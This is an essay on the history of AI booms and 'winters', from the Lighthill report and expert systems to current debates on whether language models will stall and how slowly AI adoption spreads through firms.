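American policy changed for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from paying for research without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates the explicit restriction on ARPA to 1973. The agency, by then renamed DARPA, began asking researchers for specific military uses. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled hearing that DARPA would teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

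Britain's most important AI laboratory was Donald Michie's at the University of Edinburgh, which a large grant from the Science Research Council had helped to establish in the 1960s. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), by the early 1970s the laboratory's members were quarrelling over administrative work and access to computers, and the council was worried that British AI was not producing the promised results. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess the field.

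Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1973) approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. It opposed funding the work that tried to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, which had been Michie's aim. Lighthill blamed the disappointing results largely on combinatorial explosion. McCarthy, who debated him on BBC television, objected that AI researchers had recognised that problem from the beginning.

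The report was a weak basis for judging a whole field. Lighthill described it as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. It may not have been very independent either. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) finds that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance, and traces his criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

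After the report, British AI research shrank to a few universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. The government did not support it on a large scale again until 1983, when it launched Alvey, a £350 million programme for computing research.

DARPA also cut its speech research severely after a five-year programme that began in 1971. The programme aimed to build systems that could understand connected speech with a limited vocabulary, and three groups of contractors demonstrated their systems in 1976. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which came closest to the original goals, relied on information about possible sentences that its designers had built in. According to a common account, DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year in 1974, but that is hard to reconcile with demonstrations in 1976.

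### Whether the 1970s were a winter

These events affected a few prominent laboratories, and Haigh argues that the rest of the field was growing fast. He looked at SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year after it. The whole ACM grew by less than 50% from 1969 to 1978, when one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

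Conferences and publications grew too. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, compared with ten pioneers at the Dartmouth workshop. The phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared more and more often in English books throughout the 1970s. In 1979, American researchers founded their own AI association.

Some of this growth came from the expansion of computer science as a whole. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in the subject in 1970–71 and 15,121 in 1980–81, an increase of about 20% a year. AI at least kept up with that expansion, which is evidence against the idea that people had lost interest in AI.

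Haigh has much less evidence about money. He gives no yearly totals for AI funding, and SIGART membership is a weak guide to it because joining cost far less than running a laboratory. But Ron Ohlander, a later DARPA official, said in 1984 that most of the agency's AI programme had survived the end of the speech project. He had not been there at the time and was repeating what colleagues had told him. Together these sources suggest that the decade was painful for the leading laboratories but good for most other people in AI.

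### Expert systems and the second boom

In the late 1960s and 1970s, many researchers concluded that programs needed knowledge more than general reasoning ability. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford developed expert systems, which use specialists' knowledge to make decisions in one narrow field. His group's early systems worked out the structure of chemical compounds and diagnosed blood infections.

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A program called the inference engine applied the rules to each new case. When the system got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the answer, asked the specialist what was missing and revised the rules. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a human expert.

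The best-known example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's order into a complete list of parts that would work together, and its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other accounts say $40 million over six years, so the true benefit is quite uncertain.

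Companies rushed to copy DEC. By 1985 they were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. Several firms, including two that came out of MIT, sold expensive workstations for running Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used. A founder of one expert-systems company recalled that new ones seemed to appear every week.

Governments added to the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme, costing about $400 million, to build computers that could reason with logic and communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. In 1983 DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade, and Britain and the European Community launched their own programmes.

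DARPA promoted the initiative to Congress by promising military systems, including a self-driving vehicle. Haigh notes that the plan assumed existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. The plan therefore depended on the kind of extrapolation from small demonstrations that ALPAC had criticised in the 1960s.

### The origin of the term "AI winter"

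In 1984, a panel on the boom at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual meeting in Austin, Texas, made the term "AI winter" famous. Some later accounts credit Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale with the warning, but the transcript, which McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985), shows that Minsky was not on the panel. The speakers were Drew McDermott of Yale (chair), the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, Schank, Ohlander of DARPA (whom the journal's list of authors omits), B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University and John McDermott.

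Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would give up, every start-up would fail and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter". The phrase alluded to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war would cool the planet. He did not think the worst case, or even a milder version, was very likely.

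Schank worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject. He expected that when those groups disappointed them, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Department of Defense, who would cut research. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", though later retellings describe a chain reaction in which researchers grow pessimistic, the press follows and then the funders withdraw.

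Other speakers were calmer. John McDermott argued that people who had expected too much would become better informed and would not necessarily withdraw their support, provided some systems were useful. When someone in the audience asked for examples other than his own XCON, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them. Ohlander expected many AI companies to fail but thought government funding would last and probably grow. Chandrasekaran predicted an "AI dusk", in which researchers would leave commercial applications to others and return to harder problems.

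### The collapse after 1987

The market for Lisp machines, computers with special processors that ran Lisp programs quickly, collapsed in 1987. Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become fast enough to do the same work for much less money, so buyers had little reason to pay extra. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year.

Expert systems had problems that faster computers could not fix. They did not learn, so someone had to write new rules whenever a company changed its products or procedures. They also failed badly on cases their rules did not cover, because they had no general knowledge. Knowledge engineers had to get each rule from specialists, who often could not state everything they knew.

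Adding rules to an expert system became harder as it grew, because a new rule could change which other rules applied or contradict their conclusions. A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs of rules that might conflict, while one with 4,800 has about 11.5 million. Most pairs never interact, but the people maintaining the system have to know which ones do. Expert systems were meant to replace scarce experts, but maintaining them required specialists who were also in short supply. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that, especially since the shortage had driven up wages.

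Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which companies began to sell at around the same time. Start-ups marketed both products, which had begun as bold university and industrial research. Oracle and other database companies thrived because almost any firm could use their software for its records, but most customers never developed the skills to use expert systems well. So high expectations alone do not explain the collapse.

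In the mid-1980s Doug Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading. He estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years. His successors have since accumulated 30 million rules, but Cyc never achieved his original aim, partly because it proved impossible to keep so much knowledge consistent.

Government support declined over the next few years. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. It scaled back Strategic Computing, partly because of wider budget cuts, and moved its computing research towards supercomputers. Japan's project ended in the 1990s without reaching its original goals.

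This time the whole field felt the effects. In *Between the Booms* (2024), Haigh reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Start-ups could no longer raise money, and university researchers found grants harder to get. By 2010 English books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. However, universities kept teaching AI, and companies kept using some rule-based programs under names such as "business logic". Drew McDermott had foreseen that people would rename their projects.

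### How many winters there were

AI is usually said to have had two winters, one from 1974 to 1980 and another from 1987 to either 1993 or 2000. Haigh counts only one, which started in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades. The disagreement is mostly about what has to decline for a period to count as a winter. Glover's definition requires a drop in both funding and interest. The period after 1987 clearly meets that definition, but in the 1970s interest rose while funding fell at some leading laboratories.

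Grunewald's definition, a fall of at least half in yearly global investment, is hard to apply to either period because it requires worldwide totals. The American and British record may also not reflect what happened elsewhere. In South Korea, for example, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Counting each approach separately gives more winters, and they overlap with booms in other approaches. American machine translation was out of favour from 1966 until the 1980s. Neural networks were neglected from about 1969 to the mid-1980s, a period that includes the rise of expert systems. Galanos (2023) urges historians to think beyond the division into winters and summers, partly because AI developed alongside applications of the internet.

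Carchidi uses "winter" to mean a technical slowdown, which leads to yet another answer, because the test is then whether AI systems stopped improving.

### What happened to capabilities

Speech recognition improved through both downturns. IBM began working on it in the 1970s, hoping to create demand for its large computers. Most AI researchers thought a program would need extensive knowledge of the world to understand language. Their standard example was the pair of sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". To parse them correctly, a program would apparently have to know that fruit flies exist and time flies do not.

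Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used statistics instead. If A is the recorded sound and W is a possible sequence of words, the system looks for the sequence that maximises

$$P(W)\times P(A\mid W)$$

The first factor is the probability of that sequence in English, which the group estimated by counting how often words follow one another in a large body of text. The second is the probability that someone saying those words would produce the recorded sound. "There" and "their" sound the same, so the second factor cannot separate them. The system can still choose the right word after "over", without using their meanings, because "over there" is far more common than "over their".

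This method needed a great deal of text, which was scarce in electronic form. IBM got much of it from 100 million words of legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. By 1984 its system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful. Keeping up with a speaker required processing nearly 6,000 times as fast as in 1984, assuming a night is eight hours and a sentence takes five seconds to say. That gain probably came partly from better methods and partly from faster hardware.

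Computing power grew steadily through both supposed winters. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and its Pentium III of 1999 had 9.5 million, so the count doubled every two years and four months on average. The cost of each transistor fell as chips held more of them. AI funding had little influence on this trend, because people bought computers mainly for other purposes.

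Chess programs benefited directly from faster hardware. In 1983 Belle, a Bell Labs machine that examined about 160,000 positions a second, became the first to earn the title of US master, which requires a rating of 2,200. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2,800. A player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 3% of the available points. Speed had doubled about ten times between the two machines, so the gain was roughly 60 points per doubling, although Deep Blue was also better at judging positions. Its win came 39 years after Newell and Simon forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

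Statistical methods spread to machine translation in the late 1980s, when IBM applied them with impressive results. By about 1992 they had replaced hand-written rules in much of language research. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised backpropagation, a way to calculate how each weight in a multilayer network contributes to the network's errors. This solved the training problem that had held back neural networks since the 1960s. Ten years later, commercial machines were using neural networks from Bell Labs to read handwritten digits on cheques.

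Speech recognition, chess, machine translation and handwriting recognition all improved while AI funding was falling after 1987. Programs that relied on hand-written knowledge made much less progress. AI progress therefore did not halt altogether, but no index like Epoch AI's covers these decades, so nobody can say whether the average rate of improvement across all of AI fell.

These advances also needed money. IBM funded its speech research to sell computers and did not regard it as AI. The US Postal Service supplied the data for Bell Labs' early work on handwriting because it wanted machines to read ZIP codes. Even within the Strategic Computing Initiative, speech recognition progressed well while other projects disappointed. Research continued where funders had reasons to pay for it that did not depend on enthusiasm for AI. This makes improvement during a winter weaker evidence that capabilities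 would survive a loss of all funding.

### What the two cycles shared

In both cycles, researchers and sponsors expected methods that worked on small problems to work on large ones. The 1954 translation program needed only 250 words, SHRDLU handled a few blocks, and XCON's first version had 480 rules. Larger versions ran into problems that the demonstrations had not revealed, such as ambiguous words, combinatorial explosion and conflicting rules. Funders also judged AI mainly by practical results, and some of their cuts had political causes, including the Vietnam War in the first cycle and federal budget cuts in the second.

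The 1970s downturn mostly hurt laboratories that depended on government grants, because AI had few commercial customers. Even so, the number of researchers kept rising. The 1980s boom drew in hundreds of companies with products to sell. When those products proved too expensive to maintain, or cheaper computers replaced them, investors and corporate AI departments withdrew along with the government.

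Symbolic AI also remained the dominant approach after the first downturn, but the second weakened its position. Haigh thinks this loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones, and AI research became much more varied in the 1990s. It included work on neural networks, which underlie today's language models. A later column in *Communications of the ACM* points out that companies can easily deploy these networks at scale through cloud services, whereas the search-based techniques students learned in the early 1990s would have failed on real problems.

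## The case that language models will stall

There are two independent arguments that language models will stall, one historical and one technical. The first is that AI researchers have repeatedly mistaken a method that suited some problems for a general solution. The second is that language models lack some ability that more text and computing power will not supply. The historical pattern could recur because of a weakness that nobody has yet identified, and the technical argument could be right even if the earlier booms had never happened.

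### The argument from history

A new method's first successes reveal little about its limits, because researchers start with problems that suit it. People discovered the weaknesses of SHRDLU and XCON, for example, only when they tried to extend them.

Language models may have a similar hidden limit in work that a program cannot check. Some of their largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where programs can score the attempts, but METR's staff found no use for the AI evaluations that models designed. If this gap lasts, rapid progress on automatically scored tasks will not reliably predict progress on other work.

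*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the present boom with the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. In both, one method came to dominate AI research, companies invested heavily and the method needed special hardware. The paper also describes two commercial problems with expert systems that could recur. Companies such as Teknowledge sold "shells", which were inference engines without rules, but customers wanted finished products for their own industries because collecting the knowledge was the main expense. Many expert systems also did only a small part of someone's job. For example, a program that diagnosed illnesses saved doctors little time because they spend most of their time on other things.

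The differences he points out are mostly in where the knowledge comes from and how large the boom is:

| | Expert systems | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Rules written by hand | Text from the internet |
| Weakness of that knowledge | Expensive to collect and maintain | Unchecked, and very hard for people to inspect |
| Papers naming the method in their titles at the AAAI conference | 8 in 1980 | 1 in 2022, 264 in 2025 |
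| Corporate investment | About $1 billion in 1985 | Over $252 billion in 2024, for all AI |
| Special hardware | Made in small numbers, mainly for research laboratories | Made by some of the world's richest companies |

Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment (an AI winter), realism or "explosion". Under realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems, as rule-based processing eventually did inside Oracle's databases. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did. Senator hopes for realism and considers it by far the most likely outcome, but he does not rule out that scaling will lead to AGI. He also worries that competing companies could deploy models carelessly and cause a disaster, after which governments would regulate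 heavily and funding would disappear.

His comparison is better evidence about funding than about capabilities. He leaves aside whether language models can reason or reach AGI, so he gives no technical reason to expect a stall. He also wrote soon after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, before the large gains of 2026.

One reply to the historical argument is that it counts only the methods that disappointed people. Statistical speech recognition and chess programs kept improving for decades, and a fair base rate would include them. Language models are much more general than expert systems, which needed new rules for every subject. They have also already passed the kind of test that SHRDLU failed, since their time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours. They may still have a limit, but it must lie well beyond the first demonstrations.

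Sceptics have also generalised too far before. Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer networks was correct, but it was a poor forecast for neural networks in general.

### LeCun and models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a "world model". In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes this as a component that predicts what would happen next if the system took a given action in its present situation. The system could then compare the predicted results of several actions and choose the best. He wants the world model to predict only the features that matter. A system driving a car, for example, should predict where the other cars will go but not how every leaf will move.

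LeCun argues that text contains too little information for a model to learn how the physical world works. A large language model might train on 10¹³ tokens, or about 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for around 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore received about 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, over 50 times as much as the model. But most of those bytes repeat what the child saw a moment earlier, and people who are blind from birth still learn to reason. Developers can also train models on images and video, so the lack of visual information in text need not limit them.

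He has a second argument, about errors in long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never. The formula therefore predicts that models do worse when they write more. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better on the mock mathematics competition when it could write more before answering. Models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so most errors are recoverable.

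Experiments on whether predicting sequences produces a world model have had mixed results. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the model predicted legal moves for the new position. Vafa and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained a similar model on taxi routes in New York. It gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%.

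The taxi model shows how early success can hide a limit, since its performance on ordinary journeys did not reveal its faulty map. But both experiments used small models trained on one kind of data, so neither settles what the largest models can learn.

In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. This can be tested by 2030 if people agree on what counts as the central component. A more direct test would be whether systems built around his kind of world model learn unfamiliar physical tasks from less experience than systems built around language models.

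### Marcus on abstraction and reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks are bad at learning rules that apply to any input. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discusses a network trained to copy binary numbers using only examples that end in 0. A person who saw those examples would guess that 0111 becomes 0111. The network answers 0110, because it has learned always to produce a 0 as the last digit. Marcus expects language models to fail in the same way whenever a problem differs enough from their training data, however much data they have. He proposes combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which can apply a rule to any value.

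*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025) seemed to support him. Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the researchers added discs, even when the instructions included a correct procedure.

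Critics of the study replied that the models failed partly because they had to write out every move. Solving the puzzle with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for 15, so the full list can exceed a model's output limit. A model can instead write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Marcus thinks this supports his view, because the model is then relying on a symbolic program. If so, he could be right about the models' weakness, and they could already be using the remedy.

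The results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar environments, are harder to reconcile with his view. Even with the standard harness, the best score rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months. Developers may have prepared their models for this style of test, but so large a gain would be hard to explain if the models could never abstract.

The evidence on reliability is more favourable to Marcus. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* describes a Google model that scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. In February 2026 the company Opper asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 answered "walk", which would leave the car behind. In *The Model Says Walk*, Yubo Li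 and colleagues found that, in six open-source models, the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as strongly as the purpose of the trip. IBM replied that the question was also ambiguous about what the user wanted.

These failures may not last, since developers can train a model on clocks or car washes once the problem is well known. Marcus would answer that teaching a model to answer one question does not fix the underlying weakness. People could test this by writing new questions of the same kind after each model's release and checking whether the failure rate falls. Another measure is the time horizon at an 80% success rate, which requires more consistency than the usual 50%. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

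Marcus also predicted in 2022 that by 2029 no AI system would be able to do more than two of five tasks he listed. The tasks included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.

### Sutskever and Hooker on the end of easy scaling

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, helped establish scaling as a strategy. In a December 2024 talk, he said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, this time with much larger computers.

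Sutskever thinks the missing ability is generalisation. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who does nearly as well after 100. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. Reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores faster than general ability if developers choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

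He nevertheless expects a system that can learn as well as a person within five to 20 years, though researchers would first have to find a better way for models to learn, which they could then scale up. So far, the end of easy pretraining has not slowed the rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This fits his view if new methods produced most of the gain, but it counts against the claim that progress depended on pretraining alone.

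In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who formerly led Cohere's research lab, argues more narrowly that simply building larger models is an increasingly poor bet, because the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B a year after Falcon's release with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She expects more of the gains to come from better data, better training methods and extra computation when a model answers.

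The comparison is a little less dramatic when measured in compute. Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, Llama used about 19% as much as Falcon:

$$\frac{8\times 15}{180\times 3.5}\approx 0.19$$

It therefore replaced much of the missing size with more text, which is also a form of scaling. The rest of its advantage came from better data and methods, which Aschenbrenner would count as algorithmic progress. Even if a small model beats last year's large one, size may still help, because a larger model trained with the new methods might do better. Researchers could test Hooker's claim by training models of several sizes with the same up-to-date methods and measuring how much better the largest performs.

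### The AI100 panel

In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts reached a similar conclusion for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 but thinks it is running into limits on data and compute. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel found that new, high-quality data is running short and compute for the leading models is too expensive. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning.

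Hooker was a member of the panel, so its conclusion is not independent support for her view. The panel also did not forecast a stall. According to Smith, it called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and said the next five should be just as surprising if that pace continues.

Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. Its evidence includes a rise in scores from 60% to nearly 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. This example is weak because OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A score near 100% may therefore partly reflect memorised answers.

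The two Stanford publications are still compatible, because AI100 assessed one way of improving models and the index assessed the results. Stanford HAI also found that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while training compute has kept rising, although the leading laboratories no longer disclose their models' sizes. Synthetic data (text generated by models) has not yet replaced real data in pretraining. These findings support the panel's concern about data and its view that progress no longer comes mainly from larger models.

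### The AI effect

Defenders of language models often accuse critics of no longer regarding an achievement as a sign of intelligence once a machine has managed it, a tendency known as the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines have not done yet. The usual example is chess, which many people thought required real intelligence until Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Afterwards they described the machine's method as mere calculation.

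The AI effect can make AI seem to be always failing, because people stop treating a task as important once AI can do it. But people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about a test. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so its victory showed that chess requires less general ability than many had assumed. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake by treating a high score as proof of the broad ability that the test's name suggests. Both sides can avoid these mistakes by agreeing beforehand on what a result would mean, as Marcus tried to do with his five tasks.

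### Insufficient methods and stalled progress

None of these critics' technical objections is enough to establish that AI progress will stall, because they concern only one method and researchers could try others. If LeCun is right that language models alone will not suffice, a company could still attach a world model to a language model, or replace the language model altogether, and capabilities could keep rising.

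Something like this has already happened, because developers have added reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning to pretraining. Someone who said in 2023 that pretraining alone would not produce reliable mathematical reasoning could claim to be right, even though the models' mathematical ability has improved enormously. The dispute depends partly on whether people still call the resulting systems language models.

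Forecasting a stall also requires assuming that existing methods will run out of large gains and that their replacements will arrive much later. Neural network research went through such a gap from 1969 to the mid-1980s. Sutskever's range of five to 20 years allows for another, although he does not predict that current models will stop improving in the meantime.

If systems with a different design overtook language models on unfamiliar tasks while using similar amounts of data and compute, that would be evidence that language models are insufficient, but it would also be progress. There would be evidence of a stall if gains were much slower for several years across many kinds of test, including new ones that models have not mastered, while researchers kept trying other methods.

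## The case for steady progress with slow effects

AI could also keep improving at its present pace and still take decades to transform society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but gradually. They expect AI to become far more capable than it was in 2025. But new capabilities affect society only after companies have built them into products and people have reorganised their work, and Narayanan and Kapoor think better models can do little to speed up that process.

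They therefore do not forecast a stall. Interest in the essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people should not become more sympathetic to their view after a weak release or more sceptical of it after a breakthrough.

### From invention to adaptation

They divide technological change into four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay.

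| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing costs, crowding into popular ideas |
| Innovation (building products) | An AI code editor | Making products reliable, learning from real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Time to learn and to change habits |
| Adaptation | "Extreme personalization" | Changes to organisations, rules and laws |

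Benchmarks mostly measure the invention stage, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that invention has been fast. They think it could slow because researchers crowd into fashionable topics, as they did when they neglected neural networks. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Their case depends little on such a slowdown, since they expect AI's effects to be slow even if invention speeds up.

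Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could lose any number of games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took over two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

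A product can also fail in real use. Epic, a health software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was meant to predict.

Even a product that works takes time to catch on. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. Adapting to a new technology is harder than adopting it, because many people have to change together. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-20th century, although everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it.

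### What factories had to change

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main precedent from the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) recounts that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed. According to the History News Network, owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines by how much power they needed, even if that made materials travel further. When they first switched to electricity, many replaced the steam engine but kept the belts, so productivity barely improved.

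The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, which spread in the 1920s. Owners could then build single-floor factories and arrange machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. Firms also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them. The full productivity benefit came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that the delay occurred because replacing old factories that still worked was unprofitable.

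AI should spread faster than electricity did in one respect, because it runs on computers that firms already own, so they don't have to wait for a building to wear out. But they may still have to redesign their work, which was the step that made electricity pay off. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) points out that railways and the internet also took longer than expected to pay off. Because these are only a few famous cases, they are better evidence for a delay than for how many decades it would last.

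### How widely firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a sample of about 1.2 million businesses. It originally asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in "any business function", and the share rose to 17.3%. Nearly all of that increase must come from the new wording, since two months of growth at the earlier rate would have added less than one percentage point.

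The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. Between 20% and 23% of all firms expected to be using AI within six months. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), such expectations were accurate in the first half of 2025.

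The share of firms using AI understates how many people work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Surveys of workers give an even higher figure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. The Federal Reserve's data for that note put the share at 33% in August 2024.

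These surveys count occasional users the same as people who rely on AI all day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for the equivalent of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By that measure, AI adoption in 2024 was about as far along as electric motor adoption was in 1899. Adoption has probably grown since, but the Census figures can't show by how much.

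### From more code to more software

AI has spread fastest in software, so delays should be easiest to study there. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling each engineer's output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally check before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

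AI may not have caused the whole increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two alternative methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

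Two details fit the comparison with electrification. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and roughly doubled only after nine months of use. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the latter figure is uncertain. Electricity likewise helped new factories more than old ones. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain the difference instead of their age.

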